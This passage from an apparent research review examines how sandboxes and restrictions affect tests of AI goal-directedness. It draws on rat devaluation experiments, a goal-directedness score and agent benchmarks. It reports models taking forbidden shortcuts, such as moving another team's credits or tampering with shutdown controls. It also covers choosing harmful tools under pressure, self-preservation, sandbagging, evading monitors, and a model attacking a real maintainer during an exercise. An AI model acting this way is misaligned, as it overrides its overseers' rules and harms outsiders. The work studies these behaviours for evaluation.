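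This verdict is weak evidence about whether a frozen policy is safe. If training has produced a policy that reliably copies files to an outside server, it will copy them in any environment that works as the training environment did. Its inability to adapt makes it easier to stop, because it won't look for another route when someone blocks the first. But an evaluator who ran it in a sandbox and found that it didn't adapt would be wrong to conclude that it will do nothing when released.

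Language models are harder to classify. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before release, but the model can still change its behaviour within a conversation. If a user explains that the "delete" command now moves files to a backup folder, the model may look for another way to erase them. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies people as agents, and that it is easy to tell people in ordinary language about a change in what their actions do. It is also easy to tell a language model about such a change.

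Whether the model passes the test depends on what counts as its policy. Suppose the tester treats each conversation as a separate trial and tells the model about the change in the opening message. If the policy is the rule the model follows for the rest of the conversation, it can differ from one trial to the next, so a model with frozen weights can pass. If the policy is the complete rule that links every possible text to a response, it never changes, so no frozen model can pass. The complete rule seems the wrong choice, because a person could also be described by a single fixed rule from everything they might ever experience to everything they would do, and then people wouldn't be agents either.

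However, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) warn in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a language model's response may only extrapolate from its training text, which is full of descriptions of how people react to things. A model that reads that its reward is now worthless might pass the test by no longer working for it, but only because people in stories would stop. They also distinguish changes carried by the text of a conversation, which are gone when a new conversation starts, from changes in the weights, which last.

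Experiencing something can also affect behaviour differently from being told about it. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by getting electric shocks after seeing it, by watching someone else get them, or by being told that shocks would follow. All three groups reacted when they could see the face, but when it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the people who had only been told about the shocks did not react. A tester could therefore tell a model in some trials that a door is open, and in others let it discover an open door itself.

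### Rats with one lever

Psychologists have long run tests of this kind on animals that have few options. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines a goal-directed action as one that combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of the result. An experimenter can change either what the action causes or how much the result is worth. In the example of the mouse on ice, one experiment would make the cheese worthless, and the other would make the mouse's choice have no effect on the outcome.

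In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson reported an experiment that changed the value of an action's result. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, and gave others the pellets and the illness at separate times. Back at the lever, the rats that had come to associate the pellets with illness pressed less than the others.

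No pellets arrived during this last stage, so the rats couldn't learn by trial and error that pressing now brought something unpleasant. They had to combine what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. This test is stricter than Kenton and colleagues' version, in which the mouse may take as many runs as it needs to learn a new rule. It is also more relevant to a language model with frozen weights, which can't retrain itself after release.

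The other experiment, described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, breaks the link between the action and the food. The animal first learns to press a lever for food, and then the food starts to arrive whether it presses or not. Animals press less after this change, which indicates that they keep track of what their actions cause.

Later experiments show how much the result depends on whether the animal has noticed the change. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Without that experience, the rats apparently didn't know that the pellets would be worth less to them.

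Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half of the rats were then immediately given an injection that made them ill, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first. In another experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. The rats that tasted it again also did less of the first action. A tester who had measured only the first action, in rats that hadn't tasted the sugar again, would have missed their change in preference.

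Sometimes the test finds no effect even when the animal clearly dislikes the reward. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that had learned to avoid their reward ate or drank less of it, even in the test box, but pressed the lever as often as before. Breaking the link between lever and reward didn't change their pressing either, so it had apparently become a habit. We can't conclude from their pressing that these rats had no preference about the reward, since they consumed less of it.

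The result of a causal test can also depend on whether it measures single actions or whole sequences. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats that learned two sequences of actions. Devaluing the food or breaking the link between behaviour and food reduced the sequences that led to the affected food, but did not change the individual actions. An evaluator who examines only single commands from an AI system could similarly miss a goal that organises whole series of commands.

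These tests can work on physically restrained animals. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) fixed the heads of 27 mice in place and put their bodies in tubes. Each mouse could reach a drinking spout and two levers, only one of which produced a sweet drink. Before one test, the mice drank their fill of the flavour they had been working for, and before another they drank a different flavour. Mice with brief training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. Mice with five more days of training on the final schedule pressed about equally in both tests.

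Manusky and colleagues also reversed the effect of the lever. The drink now came every 20 seconds without a press, but each press restarted the clock, so the mice could get more by leaving the lever alone. The mice with longer training pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. All the mice were under the same physical restraint, so restraint can't explain the difference. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the mice with longer training became sensitive to both changes. This suggests that a habit can hide an animal's ability to pursue a goal without destroying it.

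Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of this test for AI agents built on language models. Two identical copies of an agent would learn by reward which response to each cue earns which outcome, one trained briefly and the other at length. The tester would then make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by silently setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase. As with the rats, the final test would give no feedback. A third copy would only get a description of the training, to check whether reading about it is enough to produce the same behaviour.

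In all of these experiments the animals had few options, often just to press or not to press, and the evidence came from changing what those options led to. The same approach works for a boxed system with a single two-way choice. Suppose an evaluator sets up ten situations, in random order, varying the value of the outcomes and the effects of the actions so that each option is sometimes the better one. A system that chooses at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the better option every time, and one that always does the same thing will fail whenever the other option is better. An evaluator can therefore still detect a goal in a system with few options, as long as the evaluator can change values and effects and the system can find out about the changes. If the system has only one option and the evaluator can't record any attempt to do something else, this method can't show whether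 it has a goal until someone gives it another option.

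## Comparing a system with the best it could do under its constraints

Evaluators can't always give a boxed system another option, because that may be unsafe, but they can allow for the restriction when they judge what the system did. A prisoner who spends every permitted hour in the library working on his appeal is pursuing his release about as hard as he can, even though he never gets out.

### Explaining behaviour by a goal plus constraints

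A wasp looking for food flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. Morgan Rogers (2022) points out in *Goal-directedness* that "it wants to be in the trap" is a better predictor of where the wasp ends up than "it wants sugar". Similarly, the best prediction of a weak chess player's results may come from assuming that the player is trying to lose. Rogers would let an explanation include both a goal and limits on the agent, such as imperfect reasoning, too little knowledge or false beliefs. On this account the wasp wants to bring food back to its nest and overestimates its chances of leaving the trap.

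Rogers also imagines an animal that can't tell sweet berries, worth +2 to it, from poisonous ones, worth −100. If one plant in fifty is poisonous, the average berry is worth 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.04, so an animal that likes sweet berries should still avoid all berries. An observer who can tell the berries apart might conclude that the animal doesn't like sweet ones.

However, an observer who assumes enough constraints can explain any behaviour. A mouse that always goes left might want cheese but be unable to turn right, or believe that cheese is always on the left, or search by a bad rule. Rogers conjectures that an observer can keep the goal simple and still fit any behaviour, by making the agent's beliefs, its lack of knowledge or its faulty reasoning complicated enough. At that point, including the goal doesn't improve the prediction. For example, "this mouse can only go left" already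 predicts every move without adding "and it wants cheese".

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) proposes to understand human thinking as the best use of limited computing resources. *The importance of constraints on constraints* (Bates, Sims and Jacobs, 2020) calls the approach worthwhile but objects that it doesn't restrict what counts as a constraint, so explanations of different mental abilities often rely on unrelated constraints.

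Rogers suggests comparing only explanations whose complexity the observer controls, so that every extra limit counts against an explanation. That should rule out the most contrived explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd ones are also among the simplest. Evaluators of boxed systems have a better safeguard. Because they built the box, they can list its limits before they look at the behaviour. Anyone can then check that the model had no browser, whereas the claim that it would have tried if it had been more confident may be an assumption that someone added afterwards to save a theory. The list doesn't include limits inside the model, such as poor planning, so the evaluator has to measure those separately.

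### Focus instead of success

The Go program AlphaGo consistently loses to its successor AlphaZero. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, argues that AlphaGo is no less directed towards winning when it loses, and proposes a measure that doesn't depend on success. The observer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, then collects all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce with that reward, including those of partly trained systems. A system's focus on the goal is high if its policy is close to one of these. For policies without randomness, the distance can be the number of situations in which they choose different actions.

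Shimi acknowledges several gaps in the definition. One is that it needs a minimum amount of training, because with none at all any starting policy would belong to the collection, and it is hard to say how much. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah gives the example of someone who likes sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. If the minimum requires training to have covered every situation, all the policies in the collection have already been trained on the fruit, and the person's sensible experiment counts against them. Another commenter, xuan, separates skill from effort by modelling an agent as a planner with its own search method and search budget. This model can represent a good searcher that spends little time on a problem, or a bad one that spends a lot and still finds the answer.

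Constraints can make focus overstate a system's goal-directedness, whereas they make MEG understate it. On a treadmill no policy ever earns the reward, so training doesn't favour any policy over another and could produce almost any of them. A mouse that runs away from the cheese would therefore count as fully focused on getting it. Joe Collman, also commenting on the post, notices that policies can trivially count as maximally focused when training never reaches the goal, and suggests scoring a system in many environments and keeping its lowest score. This would also distinguish a system that wants bananas from one that wants "bananas or a win at chess", as long as some environments have no bananas and an easy checkmate. But the evaluator would have to observe the system outside its box, or work out what it would do there.

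### Measuring how fully a model uses its abilities

Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues turned the idea into a practical test in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which they published in April 2025. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and score it as follows:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return at the model's capability − random return)

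The return is the total reward for a task, and the random return is what a policy would get by picking actions at random. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor, and one that does only as well as chance scores 0. A score below 0 means the model does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers misjudged its abilities.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, whose heights are drawn uniformly from 5 to 10 cm. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15.0 cm and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.0 cm, but its towers average 16.6 cm. Its score is its gain over a random pair divided by the gain its measuring ability allows, which is 1.6/2.0 = 0.8. Compared with a perfect builder, it would score 1.6/2.5 = 0.64, which penalises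 it for measuring badly as well as for not making full use of the ability it has.

To find the best return a model could get with its capabilities, Everitt and colleagues test each ability in a separate subtask. For the tower task, one subtask asks the model only to estimate a single block's height. Each measurement is noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height, but the model can take as many as it likes. The researchers record the model's errors, then simulate the main task by adding errors drawn from this record to the blocks' true heights and choosing the two blocks that then look tallest. They run ten thousand simulations to calculate the average height of the tower the model would build if it always measured as carefully as it did in the subtask.

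| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
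| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

The Plan and Execute task includes a mild override, since each action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. Each reply from the environment also has a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

### What the models of early 2025 did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran 30 seeds (separate random set-ups) for each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers couldn't be certain they fell short.

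The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

The goal-directedness scores differed from success on the task. No model did the Plan and Execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well in the full task as in the subtask. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building when they had nothing else to do, but did no better than the other models on the full task.

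The models might fall short only because they get worse as a conversation gets longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash struggled with some of the longer conversations. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks and mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait, at least in block tasks.

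Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouraged model still did less well than its measuring skill allowed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' answers about how motivated they are correlate with a judging model's assessment of the effort in their work. The answers also correlate with the quality of the work, so they don't separate effort from ability.

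In *GDM paper*, a short critique, Thomas Kwa points out that the test left models little room to improve. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95 per cent and even GPT-4 scored over 70, so the block tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. Kwa also notes that the method requires tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks.

Later studies have found larger gaps between ability and its use. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), language models needed information that other models held. When software made the requests and the models only had to answer, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini completed fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks that perfect play would have completed. They completed over 90 per cent when they made the requests and software answered. Answering seems no harder than asking, so inability probably doesn't explain the low score, although the second result doesn't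 prove that the models could answer. The researchers found the cause by having software take over one of the two jobs at a time, which shows that restricting a system's choices can also be informative.

Persistence can also be a misleading sign of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues treat extra measurements as evidence of it, but note that weaker models sometimes get stuck repeating an action. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studies agents that keep consulting a source after judging its results useless. When the researchers told models with 7 to 8 billion parameters their action budget, between 51 and 79 per cent of the models' answers on a failing source came on the last permitted action. Doubling the budget roughly doubled the number of queries without improving success, so an evaluator who counted queries would have been measuring the budget rather than goal-directedness.

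### When the estimate of what was possible is wrong

In the corridor with a wall across its right-hand end, a hungry mouse can score 1 or 0 depending on whether the evaluator knows about the wall. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The hungry mouse gets it half the time, which is the best any policy can do, and a random mouse gets it a quarter of the time. The hungry mouse therefore scores (0.50 − 0.25)/(0.50 − 0.25) = 1. An evaluator who doesn't know about the wall will use the figures for an open corridor, where random choice succeeds half the time and the best policy always succeeds. The same mouse then scores (0.50 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0 and appears uninterested in the cheese, even though only the wall kept it from doing better.

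The same can happen to a language model if the evaluator tests its abilities outside a sandbox and its performance inside one. Suppose the sandbox allows only one measurement per block, and the best towers anyone could build that way average 16.6 cm. A model that builds them is doing all it can, but compared with the 17.0 cm it could reach with unlimited measurements, it scores 0.8, the same as the careless model in the earlier example.

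Time limits are an easy constraint to overlook. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) tested models on smartphone tasks and examined 44 failures. In ten of them, o4-mini had run out of permitted steps, which never happened to GPT-4o. This was because o4-mini kept going back to correct its mistakes, while GPT-4o tended to carry on regardless. A step limit can therefore count against the model that tries harder. Everitt and colleagues left out runs that exceeded their limit, usually about 100 steps. This avoids scoring those runs as failures, but it could also remove some of the most persistent attempts.

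Small errors add up in long tasks too. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that follows any single instruction 90 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it will follow all the instructions in a set of five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent of the time, and an evaluator who expected 90 per cent would call it lazy. Mistakes can also spread from one step to the next. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), models that handle images as well as text had a success rate of 0.406 on reasoning steps that depended on earlier steps. The rate rose to 0.721 when the testers supplied the correct results of those earlier steps. Everitt and colleagues' simulations allow for this by carrying errors from each subtask into the next.

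An estimate of ability can also be too low, which hides unwillingness. Kwa suggests that an unexpectedly low score could be a sign of sandbagging. But if a model also holds back on the subtasks, the evaluator will underestimate its abilities. The careless model would score a perfect 1 if it were also careless enough when measuring in the subtask to lower its apparent best to 16.6 cm. The method depends on short subtasks taking less motivation than long tasks, which is plausible for an impatient model but much less so for one trying to look incapable.

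Evaluators can rely less on these estimates by looking at how performance changes when the task changes. Arghal and colleagues found that their grid-world agent did worse as the task got harder but was little affected by changes unrelated to its goal. These comparisons don't require the evaluator to know exactly how good the agent could be, and a sandbox usually permits them.

### When there is little room to do better than chance

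Even with an unbiased estimate, the score becomes unreliable when the best return is close to the random one, because the formula divides any error in the numerator by the gap between them. If the numerator has a standard error of 1 and the gap is 10, the score has a standard error of 0.1. If a sandbox reduces the gap to 0.5, the score's standard error rises to 2, which makes it useless when most scores should lie between 0 and 1. Getting back to 0.1 would take about 400 times as many runs, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. The evaluator also has to estimate the gap, which adds more error.

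In the tower task, the height gap between a random pair and the tallest pair averages 2.5 cm with five blocks and 1.25 cm with three. With two blocks, only one pair is possible, so the gap is zero. Without the measuring tool, the model can only guess, so on average it can't do better than a random pair, however many blocks there are.

When there is no gap, the score is 0/0, which is undefined, so it is clear that the test couldn't have detected the goal. MEG gives a system with only one action a score of zero, which is easier to mistake for evidence that the system has no goal.

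Restraint needs different treatment because the best return stays high. Suppose the mouse can go left, go right or stay put, and a cat is sitting beside the cheese. Random choice gets the cheese one time in three and the best policy always gets it, but the mouse stays put and never gets it. Its score is (0 − ⅓)/(1 − ⅓) = −0.5. This score correctly measures how the mouse uses its ability to reach cheese, but it doesn't show whether the mouse would eat the cheese if the cat left.

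### Goals that nobody gave the system

Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They point out that training may have given it other goals, such as keeping its answers short or finishing promptly, which could compete with careful measuring. A score of 0.8 might therefore reflect either a weak drive to build towers or a strong drive to be brief. A model with a latent goal of copying itself to an outside server could score 1 on every block task, since stacking blocks well doesn't interfere with it.

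An evaluator could use a different return in the formula, such as 1 if the model copies itself and 0 if it doesn't. But the evaluator would have to think of that goal first, and then estimate the model's ability to achieve it by asking it to carry out the steps, so a model that refused would look unable. In a sandbox without a network connection, the best return and the random return are both zero, so the score is undefined for the goal the evaluator is worried about.

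Other researchers measure broader tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that measuring what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do, improves predictions of its performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of tendencies so that evaluators don't have to invent new ones for each problem. The battery uses instructions to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3 and estimates the model's natural position from its responses. It covers more than the goal of a single task, but only the tendencies on its list, just as benchmarks of unwanted behaviour cover only the behaviours they test for.

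## Experiments that change what language model agents can do

Several recent experiments directly test how a model's tendencies change when its options do, which measuring its general tendencies doesn't show. They give a model the same task many times, but vary which routes to success are open, allowed or useful. The results suggest that a restriction can bring out a tendency as well as hide one.

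### Seven jobs with a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models as assistants working at a computer terminal. Each of the seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of credits for its cloud services. The official procedure is to scale services down and request an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the shortcut is to tamper with the controls that are about to shut down the machine the model is using. The prompt describes the job but not the shortcut, which the model has to find among the files and tools. Software checks what the model did, so the score doesn't depend on the model's account of its reasons.

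Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to take such shortcuts because of instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for very different goals. For example, a system can't pursue any goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

Each task has eight variants, and most comparisons between them change one thing at a time. Each model attempted every variant of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per variant. The paper gives the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts can be calculated from the differences and total it reports.

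| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| As baseline, but someone is watching | 6 |
| As baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
| As baseline, but policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
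| As baseline, but the official route is blocked | 37 |

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The policy allowed it in 18 of those, so there were fewer clear violations. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

### When the official route stops working

Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, far more than any other change. This is a case of effect blocking because the official tools are still available but can no longer complete the task.

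In the baseline, both routes lead to success, so a model with the goal of finishing its task doesn't need to break a rule. Across the variants with a working official route, the models completed 98.9 per cent of their tasks, nearly always by that route. When the official route is blocked, a model can finish the task only by breaking the policy. As with MEG, having fewer ways to succeed can make a goal easier to detect.

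In most runs with a blocked route, the model did not finish the job. In the cloud-credit task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and stopped. GLM-5.1, in the same position, transferred the credits and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the accounts later. A difference like this between two models could easily go unnoticed in the baseline.

A sandbox that offers a permitted way to do everything may therefore make a model look more obedient than it is. Disabling the shortcut as well would again hide the difference between models that try to take it and models that don't. In the credit task, the software counts only successful transfers, so a model that tried a disabled transfer would get the same score as one that never considered it.

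The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used other language models to review the 86 cases, they found three apparent scoring errors. Two were runs with a blocked route in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to take the shortcut. Leaving those out reduces the increase to 14.8 points. The result may also apply only to these tasks, in which the model always had a way around the obstacle.

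### A shortcut that no longer helps

Comparing the two variants in which the policy permits the shortcut comes closest to a causal test. The models took the shortcut in 17 runs when it helped to complete the task and in one run when it didn't. Permission was the same in both variants, so it can't explain the 7.6-point difference. A model that took shortcuts out of habit, or because it tried every tool it found, should have kept taking them when they didn't help.

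Whether a shortcut was useful seems to have mattered more to the models than whether it was allowed. When they had no other way to finish, they took a useful but forbidden shortcut 37 times. They took a useless but permitted one only once. The review of individual runs supports this reading, as it confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as attempts to complete the task. In 74 of them, the model had tried the official route first.

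A full causal test would make each option the better one in turn while holding the policy fixed. It would also need more cases. The comparison between the useful and useless shortcuts is based on 18 shortcuts from only seven tasks and ten models, so the runs are not independent.

This comparison detects the goal given in the prompt, which is to complete the job. It gives little evidence of whether a model would also protect itself or acquire resources for reasons of its own. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that their benchmark records "what models do in the environment, not their latent goals". They also found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users.

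### Two tools for the same job

A model may keep to the official route only because it never found the shortcut. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by giving the model both options. In each of 979 scenarios, they provide a safe tool and an unsafe one, tell the model that either will complete the task, and warn it about the harm the unsafe one would do. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself. The unsafe tools are simulations that any model can call, so whether a model chooses the safe or the unsafe tool should depend on its propensity rather than its capability.

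In practice the tools are not quite equivalent. The safe tool, unlike the unsafe one, needs information that the model may have to collect first. It also never works, because every correct call returns an error message reporting a fault in the software behind it. Every run therefore tests the model with the safe route blocked, even before the experimenters add any pressure.

They then send up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline, lost revenue or plans to replace the model. On average, the twelve models they tested chose the unsafe tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios without such messages and in 46.9 per cent by the end of the sequence. The final figures ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

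Some of the increase in unsafe choices under pressure may come from models having more chances to make one. A run without pressure lasts at most 12 turns and a full run at most 156, and a single unsafe call at any point decides the score. o3 chose the unsafe tool in 2.2 per cent of scenarios without pressure. If it had that chance independently at each of the 13 levels (one without pressure and twelve with it), it would reach 25 per cent even if the messages had no effect, which is more than it reached in the experiment. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39 per cent, but that model reached 77.8 per cent, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain its result. Sending some models twelve neutral messages would help separate the effect of pressure from the effect of more time.

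Another comparison changed only the name of the unsafe tool, for instance from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool's effects and the warning about it stayed the same, yet harmless-sounding names raised the average from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent, and the figure for o4-mini from 15.8 to 59.3. A system that chose tools purely by their effects would ignore the name. Researchers who change an action's effects and see a model's behaviour change should therefore check whether a change of wording alone would produce the same result.

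Two options can be enough to reveal a goal, as the experiments on rats with a lever showed, but only if the experimenter varies what the options lead to. In PropensityBench, the safe tool always fails and the unsafe one always works. A model that picks the unsafe tool may have the goal of finishing the task, but it may also be deferring to the senior manager who sent the last message, or trying the only thing that hasn't failed yet. Two further conditions would help distinguish these explanations. In one, the safe tool would work, so a model whose only goal was to finish the task wouldn't need the unsafe one. In the other, the model would know that neither tool worked, so it would have no task-related reason to call the unsafe one.

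Models in PropensityBench can also give up instead of using either of the two tools. GPT-4o abandoned the task at 52 per cent of the pressure levels, which suggests that it often preferred to fail rather than use the unsafe tool. A forced choice between the tools would have hidden that preference.

### Threatening a stable answer

Another approach is to find a choice that a model makes consistently and then give the model a reason to change it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues use this approach to look for self-preservation in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026). They select dilemmas that a model answers the same way on repeated trials. They then change the situation so that the model's usual answer threatens its survival, and count how often it switches.

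Because each model is compared with itself, the test allows for differences in what models usually prefer. It still needs a control without the threat. An indifferent model that picks between two answers at random will give the same answer five times in a row in one dilemma out of 16, and about half of those apparently stable answers would switch on the next trial even without a threat. A second control could threaten something the model has no reason to value, to check that it isn't just reacting to a more dramatic story.

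Choosing only stable answers may also hide weaker motives. Suppose a model prefers its usual answer by 10 points and values its survival at 6 points on the same scale. It will keep its answer, and the test will record no self-preservation. An evaluator could detect the motive by gradually weakening the case for the usual answer until the model switches, as in Amin and Singh's gambles.

The survival test is one of 29 tasks in the framework. Huang and colleagues group the tasks into misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring, and multiply the three scores into an overall risk score. Across 13 models, this score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models carried out a harmful plan in 400 simulated cases without the monitor noticing. The correlation was weaker for individual scenarios, at 0.57.

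Multiplying the scores for motive, capability and evasion makes sense for estimating danger, since a model can do little damage without the means to act on its motive. It is less suitable for finding hidden goals. A model that scores 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for evasion gets 0.2 overall. If removing its tools cut the capability score to 0.1, the total would fall to 0.025, even though the motive was the same. An evaluator who may later return the tools should look at the motive score separately.

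### Replaying a real incident

During a security exercise run by UK AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Evaluators can also be mistaken about which restrictions are working. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another in a separate incident, although InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated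 and Behaved* (2026) says they were meant to be isolated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's incident with simulated tools, so that nothing the model did could reach anyone. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, at the point where it was about to attack. They kept its options the same but varied how much evidence the summary contained that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

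With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. Only a section explicitly telling it not to attack made a large difference, reducing attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

As with the rats that had learned to avoid a food but pressed the lever for it as often as before, a change that should have made the outcome less attractive altered one response but not another. The result counts against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked evidence that the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues think that it engaged in "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated,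 which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect that the motive was to complete the task, but say that this is hard to establish.

The same researchers also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
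|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but their stated reasons suggest they might act differently with fewer obstacles. Opus 5.5 mostly treated the attack as off limits, while GPT-5.5 mostly saw it as impractical. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models stopped by practical barriers might attack more often where attacking is easier.

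The replays of the original incident support this. GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack, even when it said in response to a question that doing so would hurt real people, whereas Opus 5.5 did not attack. The replay began with the attack already under way, which may have removed many of the obstacles that GPT-5.5 met in the new scenarios. GPT-5.5 is also one of the two models that never took a shortcut in Instrumental Choices. An evaluator who used only that benchmark and the 100 scenarios would have seen GPT-5.5 score zero on both, even though it attacked frequently in the replays.

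### Role-play, unclear instructions and suspicion of a test

A model may do something harmful because its prompt gives it a role, which is a serious problem for the 400 cases that Huang and colleagues use to check their risk score. One scenario gives the agent the role of supreme authority over the future of AI models, and another includes an instruction to keep a hidden copy of malicious software. Failures in these cases may show that a model is willing to go along with a harmful role, but the goal may have come from the prompt. Running the same scenario without the role would show how much of the behaviour remains.

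Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reduce this problem by using ordinary office jobs and putting the temptation in the files instead of the prompt. They acknowledge that role-play may be so ingrained in language models that a plain prompt doesn't remove it.

Unclear instructions explain some of the shortcuts in their experiment, since making the policy vague raised the count from 4 to 14. They also point to an earlier study in which models resisted shutdown. Later analysis traced much of that resistance to ambiguous instructions. But when models in PropensityBench were asked whether they could use the unsafe tool, they answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time, so most of their unsafe choices probably don't come from ignorance of the rule.

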